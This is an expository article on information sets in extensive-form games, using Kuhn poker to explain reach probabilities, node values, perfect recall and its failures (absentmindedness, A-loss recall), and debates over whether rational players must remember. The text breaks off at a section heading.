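# Information sets, perfect recall and the value of an information set in extensive-form games

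## Game trees and information sets

An extensive-form game is a game represented as a tree. Play starts at the root, each branch is a move open to a player or to chance, and each path ends at a leaf with a payoff for each player. In chess, both players see the whole board, so the tree is enough to describe the game. A poker player, however, has to act without knowing which of several positions she is in. Game theorists group those positions into an information set, or infoset, which is a set of one player's nodes that she cannot tell apart when choosing a move. Information sets also model sealed bids in an auction and private price limits in a negotiation. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, counts the great majority of real strategic interactions among games of this kind.

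### Kuhn poker

Full poker was far too large to analyse in 1950, so Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduced it to a game he could solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players antes one chip and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 then checks or bets one chip. If he bets, player 2 either folds and loses her ante or calls by adding a chip. If he checks, she can check or bet, and if she bets, he must fold or call. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the other player's chips, which is one chip after two checks and two after a call.

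There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences after each, so the tree has 30 leaves, one for each possible play. It also has a chance node at the root and 24 decision nodes. Each node represents the full sequence of moves that leads to it, including hidden moves. For example, KJ-check-bet is the node where player 1 drew the king, player 2 drew the jack, player 1 checked and player 2 bet.

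The table below gives a strategy profile, which is one strategy for each player. A fraction is the probability that the player takes the action; otherwise, the player checks or folds.

| Card | Player 1, opening | Player 1, after check and bet | Player 2, after a check | Player 2, after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet 1/6 | fold | bet 1/3 | fold |
| Queen | check | call 1/2 | check | call 1/3 |
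| King | bet 1/2 | call | bet | call |

These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Player 2's strategy in the table is the only optimal one, but player 1 has others. Kuhn found that player 1 may open by betting the king with any probability, as long as he bets the jack a third as often and calls with the queen with a probability equal to 1/3 plus the probability that he bets the jack. The table shows the middle of this range, where he bets the king with probability 1/2, bets the jack with probability 1/6 and calls with the queen with probability 1/2. This strategy includes both bluffing (betting the jack) and what Kuhn called underbidding (checking the king).

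### The formal definition

An extensive-form game has a finite set of players, a finite tree, and a rule that assigns every node other than a leaf to one of the players or to chance. Each branch at a chance node has a known probability, and each leaf $z$ has a payoff $u_i(z)$ for every player $i$. The game also has, for each player $i$, a partition $\mathcal{I}_i$ of that player's nodes into infosets.

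All nodes of an infoset $I$ must belong to the same player, and the same actions $A(I)$ must be available at each of them. Otherwise, as Endriss (2024) explains in *Game Theory 2024*, a player could infer something about the node from whose turn it is or which actions are available. For example, if folding were possible at one node but not at another, the player could tell the two apart. A player's strategy must also use the same choice rule at every node of the infoset.

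Endriss points out that one can define a pure strategy as a function from nodes to actions, as in a game without hidden moves, and then allow only those functions that give the same action throughout each infoset. A game with hidden information is then an ordinary tree with some strategies removed. In Kuhn poker, player 2 with the queen would do best to call a bet when player 1 has the jack and fold when he has the king. The tree alone permits this strategy, but the partition rules it out because the two nodes lie in one infoset, so she must take the same action at both.

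Kuhn poker has twelve infosets, six for each player. Player 1 has one per card at the opening and one per card after he has checked and player 2 has bet. Player 2 has one per card after a check and one per card after a bet. Each holds two nodes, because the player who moves always lacks exactly one piece of information, namely which of the two remaining cards the opponent drew. Two of the twelve are:

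- player 1 with the queen after check and bet: {QJ-check-bet, QK-check-bet}
- player 2 with the queen after a bet: {JQ-bet, KQ-bet}

### Three kinds of strategy

A pure strategy fixes one action at each of a player's infosets. Each player has six infosets with two actions at each, and so has $2^6 = 64$ pure strategies. Kuhn counted only 27 for player 1 because he left out instructions that can never apply. For example, a player 1 who always bets the jack at the opening doesn't need a plan for the jack after a check and a bet. Leaving out such instructions gives three plans per card instead of four, and $3^3 = 27$ strategies in total.

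There are two ways to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws once, before play. A behaviour strategy is a probability distribution over actions at each infoset, and the player draws independently at each one. The table above holds a behaviour strategy for each player, but Kuhn first wrote his solutions as mixed strategies, and one of them for player 1 goes like this:

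- with probability 1/3, check everything, then call only with the king
- with probability 1/2, bet the king and check the rest, then call with the queen
- with probability 1/6, bet the jack and check the rest, then call only with the king

Adding up the cases shows that player 1 bets the jack 1/6 of the time, calls with the queen 1/2 of the time and bets the king 1/2 of the time, as in the table. The mixed strategy links his plans for different cards, since whenever he plans to bet the king he also plans to call with the queen. But he holds only one card in each hand, so this link is never visible in play.

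Player 1 needs six numbers to specify a behaviour strategy, compared with 63 for a general distribution over her 64 pure strategies. Kuhn remarked that this greatly simplified his solution, because a five-dimensional set of optimal mixed strategies reduced to the one-parameter family described above. The two kinds of randomisation are interchangeable here because both players have perfect recall, which roughly means that a player never forgets what she did or knew.

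### Reach probability and node value

The reach probability of a node $h$ under a given profile, written $\pi(h)$, is the probability that play passes through $h$. It is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the path from the root to $h$. For KJ-check-bet the moves are the deal (1/6), player 1's check with the king (1/2) and player 2's bet with the jack (1/3), so $\pi(h) = 1/36$.

Sorting these factors by who made the move splits the product in two. For any player $i$,

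$$\pi(h) = \pi_i(h)\,\pi_{-i}(h),$$

where $\pi_i(h)$, the own reach, collects the probabilities of player $i$'s own earlier choices, and $\pi_{-i}(h)$, the counterfactual reach, collects those of chance and the other players. At KJ-check-bet player 1's own reach is 1/2 and his counterfactual reach is 1/6 · 1/3 = 1/18. Seen from player 2's side the same node splits differently, into an own reach of 1/3 and a counterfactual reach of 1/12.

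The probability is called "counterfactual" because it supposes that player 1 steers towards the history. For KJ-check-bet, 1/18 is the probability that play would get there if player 1 always checked the king. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes this probability as "how often the rest of the world sends you here". It can be positive where the reach probability is zero. Player 1 never bets the queen, so play never passes through QK-bet and his own reach there is 0, but his counterfactual reach is 1/6.

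A node also has a value for each player, the expected payoff from that node onwards:

$$v_i(h) = \sum_{z} \pi(h, z)\, u_i(z).$$

The sum runs over the leaves that play can still reach from $h$, and $\pi(h,z)$ is the probability of getting from $h$ to $z$. In practice one works back from the leaves. At KQ-bet player 2 calls with probability 1/3 and loses two chips, and otherwise folds and loses one, so the node is worth 4/3 to player 1. At KQ-check she checks and he wins one chip. He bets the king half the time, so the node KQ, directly after the deal, is worth 1/2 · 4/3 + 1/2 · 1 = 7/6. The same steps for every deal give these values to player 1:

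| Deal | After player 1 bets | After player 1 checks | Directly after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| JQ | 0 | −1 | −5/6 |
| JK | −2 | −1 | −7/6 |
| QJ | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| QK | −2 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| KJ | 1 | 4/3 | 7/6 |
| KQ | 4/3 | 1 | 7/6 |

The value of the root is the average of the last column, −1/18. The table has entries for QJ-bet and QK-bet even though play never reaches them, because a node's value depends on what happens from that node on, not on how likely play is to reach it.

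We can use these values to check the equilibrium directly. Player 1 knows his own card, and player 2 is equally likely to hold either of the other two. With the jack, player 1 averages (0 − 2)/2 = −1 by betting and also −1 by checking. With the king, he averages 7/6 either way. With the queen, he prefers checking, which averages −1/3, to betting, which averages −1/2. If he checks the queen and player 2 bets, calling instead of folding gains him three chips against the jack and loses him one against the king. These cancel on average, because player 2 bets a third of the time with the jack and always with the king. So player 1 is indifferent wherever he randomises, and his remaining choices (folding the jack and calling with the king after a bet) are clearly right.

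Let $\xi$ be the probability that player 2 bets the jack after a check, and $\eta$ the probability that she calls a bet with the queen. Against player 1's strategy, betting the jack lowers his payoff by $\xi/2$ in the deal QJ and raises it by $\xi/2$ in KJ, while calling with the queen lowers his payoff by $\eta/2$ in JQ and raises it by $\eta/2$ in KQ. These effects cancel in the total, so she can do no better than 1/18 by changing either probability. Any other change loses her chips. For instance, if she bets the queen after a check, player 1 folds the jack, so she wins only the ante she would have won anyway, and he calls with the king, so she loses an extra chip.

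### What infosets can express, and how the partition changes the game

Infosets can represent simultaneous moves as well as hidden cards, even though a tree puts moves in order. In matching pennies, each of two players puts down a coin. Player 2 wins a chip if the faces match, and player 1 wins a chip if they differ. In the tree, player 1 moves first, with branches for heads and tails, and the two resulting nodes of player 2 form a single infoset. Player 2 moves later in the tree but knows no more than she would if they had moved together. The tree could equally well have player 2 move first, with her move hidden from player 1. Endriss shows that any game given as a payoff table can be turned into a tree in the same way.

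Splitting player 2's infoset in two, so that she sees the coin before choosing, leaves the tree and payoffs unchanged, but she now wins every time, and the value of the game to player 1 falls from 0 to −1. Garrido-Merchán gives a single-player example in which the player gets a payoff of 1 for correctly guessing a fair coin toss. Every strategy is worth 0.5 when both nodes lie in one infoset, but the best strategy is worth 1 when the player sees the coin and each node is its own infoset.

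Farina makes changes of this kind to Kuhn poker, keeping the tree and altering only who sees what. In one variant, the dealer tells player 1 which card player 2 holds. In another, player 2 may not look at her own card, and in a third, player 1 may look at his only if he checks. Each rule partitions the same 24 decision nodes differently, and one can calculate what each rule is worth to player 1.

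| Rule | Player 1's infosets | Player 2's infosets | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kuhn poker | 6 of two nodes | 6 of two nodes | −1/18 |
| Player 1 sees both cards | 12 of one node | 6 of two nodes | 1/9 |
| Player 2 cannot see her card | 6 of two nodes | 2 of six nodes | 1/3 |
| Player 1 sees his card only after checking | 1 of six nodes, 3 of two nodes | 6 of two nodes | −1/18 |

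When player 1 sees both cards, he wins one chip whenever player 2 has the jack and loses one whenever she has the king, because the player who is sure to lose the showdown puts in no more chips. When she has the queen, he always bets the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time, and she calls two-thirds of his bets. He wins an average of 1/3 of a chip against her queen, and 1/9 of a chip across her three possible cards. When player 2 plays without seeing her card, player 1 can average 1/3 of a chip whatever she does by betting the queen and king and checking the jack. She can hold him to that by calling every bet and never betting herself.

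The rule that player 1 may look at his card only after checking does not lower the game's value to him, although he loses information because his three opening infosets merge into one of six nodes. A coarser partition only removes strategies, and here an optimal one remains. In one of Kuhn's optimal strategies, player 1 checks every card at the opening and calls with the queen a third of the time, so he doesn't need to see his card until after he checks.

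In a zero-sum game like these, a finer partition can never hurt the player who gets it, because all the old strategies are still available. It can hurt that player when the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 the football. Each gets 3 if they go together to their own favourite, 2 if they go together to the other event, and 0 if they go separately. If player 2 sees player 1's choice before she makes hers, he picks the opera, she follows, and she gets 2. If she cannot see it, there is also a credible equilibrium in which both go to the football and she gets 3.

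### Neighbouring notions

An infoset is a set of nodes, and a belief is a probability distribution over that set. The rules determine the infoset, while the belief depends on how people play. Suppose player 1 stopped bluffing and bet only with the king. Player 2, holding the queen and facing a bet, would be certain he had the king if she knew this. Her infoset would still be {JQ-bet, KQ-bet}, because the rules allow him to bet with the jack.

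The public history is what everyone has seen. After a check and a bet in Kuhn poker, the public history is "check, bet", which is compatible with all six deals. Player 1's own card then splits those six nodes into three infosets of two. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, stress that the standard tree has infosets only for the player whose turn it is, so it doesn't specify what player 2 knows while player 1 is deciding whether to call. The answer is obvious from the rules in Kuhn poker, but not in general. Kovařík and colleagues give two different assignments of knowledge, with different public information, that reduce to the same classical game. They propose adding partitions of all the nodes, one for each player and one for the public. This matters for algorithms that use public information to break a large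 game into parts, which they credit for several breakthroughs in poker. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999) had already raised the difficulty in *Synchronic information, knowledge and common knowledge in extensive games*. They observed that sentences such as "every player knows that player 1 chose a, but it is not common knowledge" have no truth value in a standard extensive game until one specifies each player's information at nodes where she does not move.

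The physical state is who holds which card and how many chips are in the pot. One infoset usually covers several physical states, since the opponent's card varies. One physical state can also correspond to several nodes. KQ-bet-call and KQ-check-bet-call end with the same cards and the same four chips, but they are separate leaves because different moves led to them. A tree keeps the full history, while a description in terms of states may omit part of it. Kovařík and colleagues build the tree by "unrolling" such a description into all the sequences it permits.

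A player has imperfect information when she is unsure where in the game she is, as in Battleship, where she does not know the position of the enemy ships. She has incomplete information when she is unsure what game she is playing, as in haggling, where the buyer does not know the seller's lowest acceptable price (both examples are from Endriss). John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to turn incomplete information into imperfect information. His construction adds a chance move at the root that draws each player's type (her payoffs, or whatever else is private) from a probability distribution known to all, and each player sees only her own type. The players' uncertainty about the game becomes uncertainty about a chance move in a larger game.

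In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a firm that may enter a market is strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise, and the incumbent firm cannot tell which. After Harsanyi's step, the incumbent has one information set with two nodes, "strong firm entered" and "weak firm entered". Fighting gives the incumbent −1 against a strong entrant and 2 against a weak one, while accommodating gives it 1 either way. If both types enter, fighting is worth 0.6 · (−1) + 0.4 · 2 = 0.2 and accommodating is worth 1, so the incumbent accommodates. It would fight if the chance of a strong entrant were below one in three. Poker can count as a game of imperfect or incomplete information, and Endriss leaves the question of which to his students. One can treat the hidden card as an unobserved move by the dealer or as the opponent's type, and the tree is the same.

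### Infosets and action-observation histories

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, describe what an agent knows by its action-observation history, the sequence of everything it has observed and done. In Kuhn poker, two nodes lie in the same infoset if and only if they give the same sequence. For example, one of player 1's infosets consists of all nodes at which he has drawn a queen, checked and seen a bet.

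Garrido-Merchán states the match as a proposition for one player. If a decision problem has finitely many steps and the player sees only partial signals of the state, grouping the nodes of its full tree by action-observation history gives a game with perfect recall. Every one-player game with perfect recall arises in this way. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar theorem for several players, which adds a condition on time. In their model every player receives some observation at every step, if only that a step has passed, so everyone can count the steps. The infosets of a classical game then coincide with action-observation histories when the game has perfect recall and is also timeable, meaning that every node can be given a time, later than that of the node before it, such that all nodes of an infoset have the same time.

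The match breaks if either condition fails. If a player forgets an earlier move, some of her infosets contain several action-observation histories. If the game has no consistent timing, a player who could count steps would learn something that her infoset is supposed to hide. Even when both conditions hold, there is a smaller mismatch, because a player has an action-observation history at every moment of play but a classical infoset only at her own turns.

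### From von Neumann and Morgenstern to Kuhn

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the first general account of games with hidden moves in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In their approach, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe it in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, a node is the set of outcomes still possible. The root contains every outcome, and each move rules some out. In Kuhn poker, the root would be the set of thirty plays, the node KJ a set of five, and KJ-check a set of three. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's account, play advances in stages, and a player always knows which stage the game has reached.

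In 1953, Kuhn's *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* replaced this with the picture that is now standard, a tree drawn as a graph, with information represented by a partition of its nodes. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, quote Kuhn's claim that the geometrical model "clarifies the delicate problem of information" and note that the tree is constructed first and the partition second. Kuhn kept one restriction on the partition, that no play may pass through the same information set twice, and dropped the requirement that all nodes of an information set lie at the same stage.

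The two accounts differ over depth, the number of moves that precede a node. Bonanno calls a game a von Neumann game if any two nodes in the same infoset have the same depth. Kuhn poker is one, with player 1's opening infosets at depth 1, player 2's at depth 2 and player 1's later ones at depth 3. In *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory* (Bonanno 2004), he proved that a game in which players remember at their own turns what they knew at earlier turns is a von Neumann game if and only if every player's knowledge can be described at every node so that nobody ever forgets anything.

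Kuhn's definition lets an infoset contain nodes at different depths, which is often harmless. Suppose a coin toss decides whether player 1 moves before player 2 or not at all, and player 2 cannot tell which happened. Her infoset then contains nodes at depths 1 and 2. Adding a dummy move with a single option to the shorter path puts all these nodes at depth 2 without changing the strategic situation.

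In other games, adding dummy moves doesn't help. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) gives an example in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she was first and receives a payoff of 1 if she is right. Each has a single infoset, containing the node where she moves first and the nodes where she moves second, so in the tree her expected payoff can't exceed 1/2. But if the organisers run the game by asking one player at one o'clock and the other at two, a player with a watch can always guess correctly. No fixed timetable prevents this leak, because one result of the toss requires player 1's infoset to come before player 2's, and the other requires the reverse.

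A game has an exact timetable if and only if shrinking every infoset to a single point, while keeping the arrows between them, produces no cycle. Games without an exact timetable can still be run with some leakage. In the guessing game, the organisers can draw a number $i$ at random from 1 to $N-1$ and ask the first player at time $i$ and the second at time $i+1$. Neither learns anything unless one of them is asked at time 1 or time $N$. The chance of that is $2/(N-1)$, or about 2 per cent with a hundred time slots. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that allowing more time can bring the leakage in any extensive-form game as low as one likes, but in some games the time needed grows so fast (as a tower of exponentials) that nobody could play them.

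## Perfect recall and the ways it can fail

A player has perfect recall if she never forgets what she did or knew at her earlier turns. This restricts how the rules can group nodes into infosets. Two nodes can share an infoset only if she has seen and done the same things on the way to each, so the paths to them can differ only in moves by chance or other players that she did not observe.

### The definitions and why they agree

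A small one-player game, called the left-right game below, helps to compare the definitions. The player goes left or right, then chooses up or down at an infoset containing both resulting nodes, so she no longer knows which way she went. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) use a tree of this kind in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to show a player forgetting her own move.

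Kuhn (1953) defined perfect recall in terms of pure strategies. A player's pure strategy allows a node if play can reach it for some combination of moves by chance and the other players. A player has perfect recall if each of their pure strategies allows either all or none of the nodes in each of their infosets. The left-right game fails this test because a strategy that begins with left allows only one of the two nodes in the second infoset.

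Reinhard Selten's 1975 definition of perfect recall does not use strategies. Hillas and Kvasov state it as follows in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are nodes in the same information set of a player, and she also moved at an earlier node $x'$ on the path to $x$. Then the path to $y$ must pass through some node $y'$ in the same information set as $x'$, and she must take the same action at $y'$ on the way to $y$ as at $x'$ on the way to $x$.

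Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's definition of 1994 compares whole records of play. Let $X_i(h)$ be the sequence of infosets that player $i$ has met on the way to $h$, with the action she took at each, ending with the infoset that contains $h$. Piccione and Rubinstein call this sequence her experience. She has perfect recall if

$$X_i(h) = X_i(h') \quad \text{for all nodes } h, h' \text{ in the same infoset.}$$

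In the left-right game, the experiences at the two later nodes differ, since one is (start, left, later) and the other is (start, right, later). Recent work such as *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses this definition.

Farina's definition, like some others, lists only the player's actions. It works as long as actions at different infosets count as different actions, even if they share a name. Otherwise, a player who sees a card, checks and then forgets the card would count as having perfect recall, because her record would be "check" whatever the card was.

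Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger proved that the definitions of Kuhn, Selten, and Osborne and Rubinstein all agree, even in games that never end or that offer a continuum of actions. For a finite tree in which no path meets an infoset twice, the argument is short:

- **Kuhn's condition implies Selten's.** Suppose Selten's condition fails, so that the path to $x$ takes action $a$ at some infoset $J$ and the path to $y$ does not. Then some pure strategy allows $y$ and takes a different action at $J$. This strategy rules out $x$, so Kuhn's condition fails as well.
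- **Selten's condition implies equal experiences.** Applying the condition in both directions shows that the paths to $x$ and $y$ contain the same choices by the player. If she met $J$ before $K$ on the way to $x$, applying it to the two nodes of $K$ shows that she also met $J$ before $K$ on the way to $y$.
- **Equal experiences imply Kuhn's condition.** A pure strategy that allows $x$ prescribes every action in the player's experience at $x$. Her experience at $y$ is the same, so the strategy allows $y$ too.

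Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also found a new characterisation of perfect recall, which they call trivial intersection. They define a choice as the set of plays that remain possible after a player takes a given action at a given information set. A player has perfect recall if and only if, for any two of her choices, either they have no play in common or one contains the other.

In Kuhn poker, player 1's choice to check the queen at the opening contains six plays, three for each card that player 2 might hold. His choice to call with the queen after a check and a bet contains two of those six. His choice to bet the queen at the opening contains four other plays, so it overlaps with neither. In the left-right game, "left" contains two of the four plays, left-up and left-down, while "up" contains left-up and right-up. These two choices share one play and neither contains the other, so the condition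 fails. The nodes of any game tree satisfy the condition. If two nodes lie on one path, the plays through the earlier one include those through the later one, and otherwise the two nodes have no plays in common. Perfect recall therefore means that a player's choices also form a tree, or several separate trees.

### Kuhn poker checked

The table lists all twelve infosets of Kuhn poker.

| Card | Player 1, opening | Player 1, after check and bet | Player 2, after a check | Player 2, after a bet |
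|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | JQ, JK | JQ-check-bet, JK-check-bet | QJ-check, KJ-check | QJ-bet, KJ-bet |
| Queen | QJ, QK | QJ-check-bet, QK-check-bet | JQ-check, KQ-check | JQ-bet, KQ-bet |
| King | KJ, KQ | KJ-check-bet, KQ-check-bet | JK-check, QK-check | JK-bet, QK-bet |
| Player's own earlier moves | none | checked this card at the opening | none | none |

Nine of the infosets meet the condition trivially because the player has not moved before. In each of the other three, player 1 has the same experience at both nodes, because he checked at the opening infoset for his card. Both players therefore have perfect recall.

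Farina's three variants of the game also have perfect recall. For example, when player 1 may look at his card only after checking, his later infosets all follow the same opening infoset and the same action, the check. Giving a player less information at the start does not break perfect recall, but taking information away later does. Suppose player 1 had to hand his card back after checking and could not remember it. His three later infosets would merge into one with six nodes, which would follow three different opening infosets.

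### Three conditions that make up perfect recall

Perfect recall combines three conditions, as Ritzberger (1999), in *Recall in extensive form games*, showed. A player must not forget what she did or what she knew, and her infosets must have an unambiguous order in time. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, give formal versions. Say that infoset $I$ comes before infoset $J$ if some node of $J$ lies further along a path from some node of $I$. The conditions can then be put like this:

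- **Order.** No infoset comes before itself, and if $I$ comes before $J$ and $J$ before $K$, then $I$ comes before $K$.
- **Knowledge.** If $I$ comes before $J$, every play through $J$ also passes through $I$. Any play that the player could rule out at $I$ she can still rule out at $J$.
- **Action.** If $I$ comes before $J$ and never after it, $J$ does not mix nodes that follow different actions at $I$.

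Together these imply Selten's condition. If $I$ comes before $J$, the order condition implies that $I$ never comes after $J$. By the knowledge condition, every path to a node of $J$ then passes through a node of $I$, and by the action condition, the player takes the same action at $I$ on all of these paths.

The left-right game violates only the action condition. Its two infosets have a clear order and every play passes through both, but the second infoset contains both the nodes that follow left and those that follow right.

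The following tree breaks only the knowledge condition. Chance tosses a coin and the player sees the result. She can then quit for a payoff of 0 or press a button to play on. If she plays on, she must guess the result for a payoff of 1, but by then she has forgotten it. Her guessing infoset contains one node that follows "heads" and one that follows "tails", so a play that she could rule out when she saw the coin becomes possible again. She remembers pressing the button, but this doesn't help because both nodes follow that action. She can win at most half the time, whereas she could win every time if she remembered the result.

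The order condition can fail without any loss of memory. Schlegel and Sun mention a trader who sends transactions to a blockchain without knowing in which order the network will process them. Suppose she must choose a large or small size for each of two transactions, A and B, and a coin toss in the tree decides which comes first. Infoset A has three nodes: one where A comes first, one where it follows a large B, and one where it follows a small B. Infoset B mirrors this, so each infoset comes both before and after the other. The knowledge condition holds because every play passes through both infosets, and the action condition doesn't apply because neither infoset always comes first.

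The order condition applies to each player's infosets separately, so perfect recall doesn't guarantee that a whole game has a consistent timetable. In the game of Jakobsen and colleagues, two players each guess whether they moved first. Each player moves only once, so both have perfect recall, but the game has no exact timetable.

### Absentmindedness

Absentmindedness means that a path of play passes through the same infoset more than once. In the smallest example, a player can stop or continue at a first node, and if she continues, she faces the same choice at a second node in the same infoset. At the second node she does not know that she has already moved, like a driver who cannot tell whether he has passed an exit. This violates the order condition, because the infoset comes before itself, and the definition by experience, because her experience is longer at the second node than at the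 first.

Absentmindedness is the extreme case of imperfect recall. In the other examples, for every node or leaf, the player has some pure strategy that allows play to reach it. An absentminded player has no pure strategy that continues once and then stops, because a pure strategy takes the same action every time she reaches the infoset.

Kuhn's definition excluded games with absentmindedness, in which a single play can pass through the same information set more than once. Hillas and Kvasov recount that John Isbell allowed them in 1957, calling games without this feature linear and the wider class nonlinear, and that the name "absentmindedness" caught on after Piccione and Rubinstein's article forty years later. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's definition of an extensive form also rules out absentmindedness, because it forbids two choices at one information set from overlapping. In the smallest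 example, the three outcomes are stopping at once, stopping at the second node and never stopping. The choice "stop" would have to contain the first two, and "continue" would have to contain the last two, because both remain possible after the player continues once. The choices would therefore overlap in the second outcome. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger defend their rule by asking why a player would regard an outcome as possible if she can prevent it. That would be inconsistent for a player who could prevent the second outcome by choosing "continue", but an absentminded player doesn't know which node she is at, so it isn't clear that the question applies to her.

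### Perfect information and A-loss recall

A game has perfect information if every infoset contains a single node. Perfect information implies perfect recall, because perfect recall only restricts infosets with more than one node. A game can also have perfect recall without perfect information. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 2 cannot see player 1's card but remembers everything she has seen. In the left-right game, by contrast, there is no hidden card or opponent, and the player is uncertain only because she has forgotten.

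Kaneko and Kline (1995), in *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall*, introduced a milder form of forgetting called A-loss recall, in which a player forgets only which action she took, not where she took it. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games*, state the condition as a requirement that, for any two nodes in one infoset, the player's experiences either are equal or first differ in the action she took at some shared infoset. The table applies this test to the four small trees.

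| Tree | Two experiences that end in one infoset | First difference | A-loss recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right game | (start, left, later) and (start, right, later) | the action at the start | yes |
| Forgotten coin | (heads, play, guess) and (tails, play, guess) | the infoset she was in | no |
| Trader's two orders | (A) and (B, large, A) | the infoset she was in | no |
| Stop or continue | (I) and (I, continue, I) | whether she has moved at all | no |

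In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) call the kind of failure in the coin example "signal loss". The player receives a signal that depends on someone else's move and later forgets which signal it was.

Under A-loss recall, a player can make up for what she forgets by remembering her plan. Kaneko and Kline proved that mixed strategies compensate for missing recall exactly when the player has A-loss recall. Suppose the left-right player earns 1 for following left with up or right with down, and 0 otherwise. Before play, she tosses a coin to choose between the plans "left, then up" and "right, then down". At the second infoset she doesn't remember whether she went left, but she can work it out from the plan she drew. She always earns 1, even though she goes left only half the time. Remembering her plan doesn't help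 the player who forgot the coin. If she plans to play on whatever she sees, knowing the plan doesn't help her work out how the coin landed. If she plans to play on only after heads, she guesses correctly whenever she plays, but she quits half the time and earns 1/2 on average, which is no better than always playing on.

Perfect recall implies A-loss recall, which in turn implies that the player is not absentminded. Neither converse holds. In the left-right game the player has A-loss recall but not perfect recall, and in the forgotten coin game the player is not absentminded but lacks A-loss recall. However, Gimbert and colleagues prove that any game without absentmindedness can be turned into an equivalent one with A-loss recall, though the new game may be exponentially larger.

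### Must rational players have perfect recall?

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger argue that an extensive form without perfect recall does not properly capture rational behaviour, and that game theorists should therefore assume perfect recall. An infoset is supposed to group nodes that a player cannot tell apart. If her own experience differs between two nodes, she could tell them apart by remembering it, so a tree that puts them in one infoset describes her wrongly. In the coin example, nothing prevents the player from using what she saw a moment ago.

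Ritzberger (1997) had earlier argued for a narrower conclusion in *Perfect Recall*, that rationality does not imply the order condition and therefore does not imply perfect recall as a whole. If a player's infosets are already ordered, however, rationality does imply the rest, because a rational player would use her memory to split any infoset that it allowed her to split. The trader, for example, is no less rational for not knowing which order the network will process first, and a better memory would not tell her. A defender of perfect recall could redraw her tree so that she picks both sizes together at one node and a coin toss follows. She would have the same four pure strategies as before, and she would now have perfect recall. But the redrawn tree assumes that one person settles both orders at one moment, so it would poorly represent a firm in which two offices each handle one order.

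Isbell proposed in 1957 that a player can be an organisation. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe his reading, the player consists of many agents who share the same interests and act on different occasions, and a strategy is the set of instructions they receive. Every agent has a perfect memory, but the organisation may have imperfect recall because its agents cannot talk to each other or because it has to keep the instructions simple. Bridge works like this if one treats North and South as a single player, since neither partner sees the other's cards. Gimbert and colleagues give a smaller example with two teammates, Alice and Bob, and a three-sided die numbered 0 to 2. Alice learns only whether the die shows 2, and Bob learns nothing. Each lays a coin heads or tails up, and they win if the coins match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. If the team is treated as one player, it knows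 at Alice's turn whether the die shows 2 but no longer knows this at Bob's turn, where all six nodes form a single information set. The team can do no better than always matching, which wins two times in three.

Alice and Bob can also be modelled as two players with the same payoffs, each with perfect recall, but this can change the solution. Suppose the left-right game pays 2 for left then up, 1 for right then down, and 0 otherwise. A single player who plans ahead will choose left and up. If two separate agents make the moves, right and down is also an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by switching alone. The dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows that perfect recall is necessary and sufficient for a game's perfect equilibria (equilibria that survive small mistakes by the players) to be the same under both descriptions whatever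 the payoffs. Without perfect recall, a modeller has to decide whether the agents coordinate.

Others accept that imperfect recall departs from ideal rationality and study it for that reason. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that game theorists often use it to model bounded rationality, since many real situations are too complex for people to base their strategies on the entire history of play. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that forgetting is only one possible cause of imperfect recall. A driver might have a perfect mental picture of every intersection and still fail to work out that he has reached the seventeenth.

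Kuhn described perfect recall in terms of what the rules of the game allow players to remember about their earlier knowledge and choices. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, object that rules cannot stop people from remembering, because memory belongs to the player. They propose to describe the rules by the messages that players receive during play, and to describe memory separately. In a friendly chess game without a written record, for example, the players see each move as it happens and have to remember the earlier ones, while an online platform displays the full list of moves. In their framework, a partition into information sets has perfect recall if and only if it can come from some flow of messages to players with perfect memories. Any other partition, including an absentminded one, can come from some combination of messages and weaker memories.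 On this account, perfect recall is a substantive assumption about the people playing, like an assumption about their attitude to risk.

Even a player with a perfect memory may want to forget something. Schlegel and Sun consider a seller of secret information whose buyer wants to inspect it before paying. Once the buyer has seen it, he has no reason to pay, so the seller won't show it. If the buyer can commit to forgetting the information unless he buys it, the seller can safely let him look. People cannot forget on command, but Schlegel and Sun suggest that AI agents could, by running on secure hardware that provably deletes what they saw. The buyer's later infoset then violates the knowledge condition as a result of his own rational choice.

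## Why a player's own reach is the same at every node of an information set

A node's reach probability is the player's own reach multiplied by her counterfactual reach, the part that comes from chance and the other players. If she has perfect recall, her own reach is the same at every node in each of her information sets, so any difference in how likely those nodes are comes entirely from chance and the other players. Kuhn's theorem on mixed and behaviour strategies and the standard linear programming method for solving two-player zero-sum games both follow from this fact.

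### The lemma

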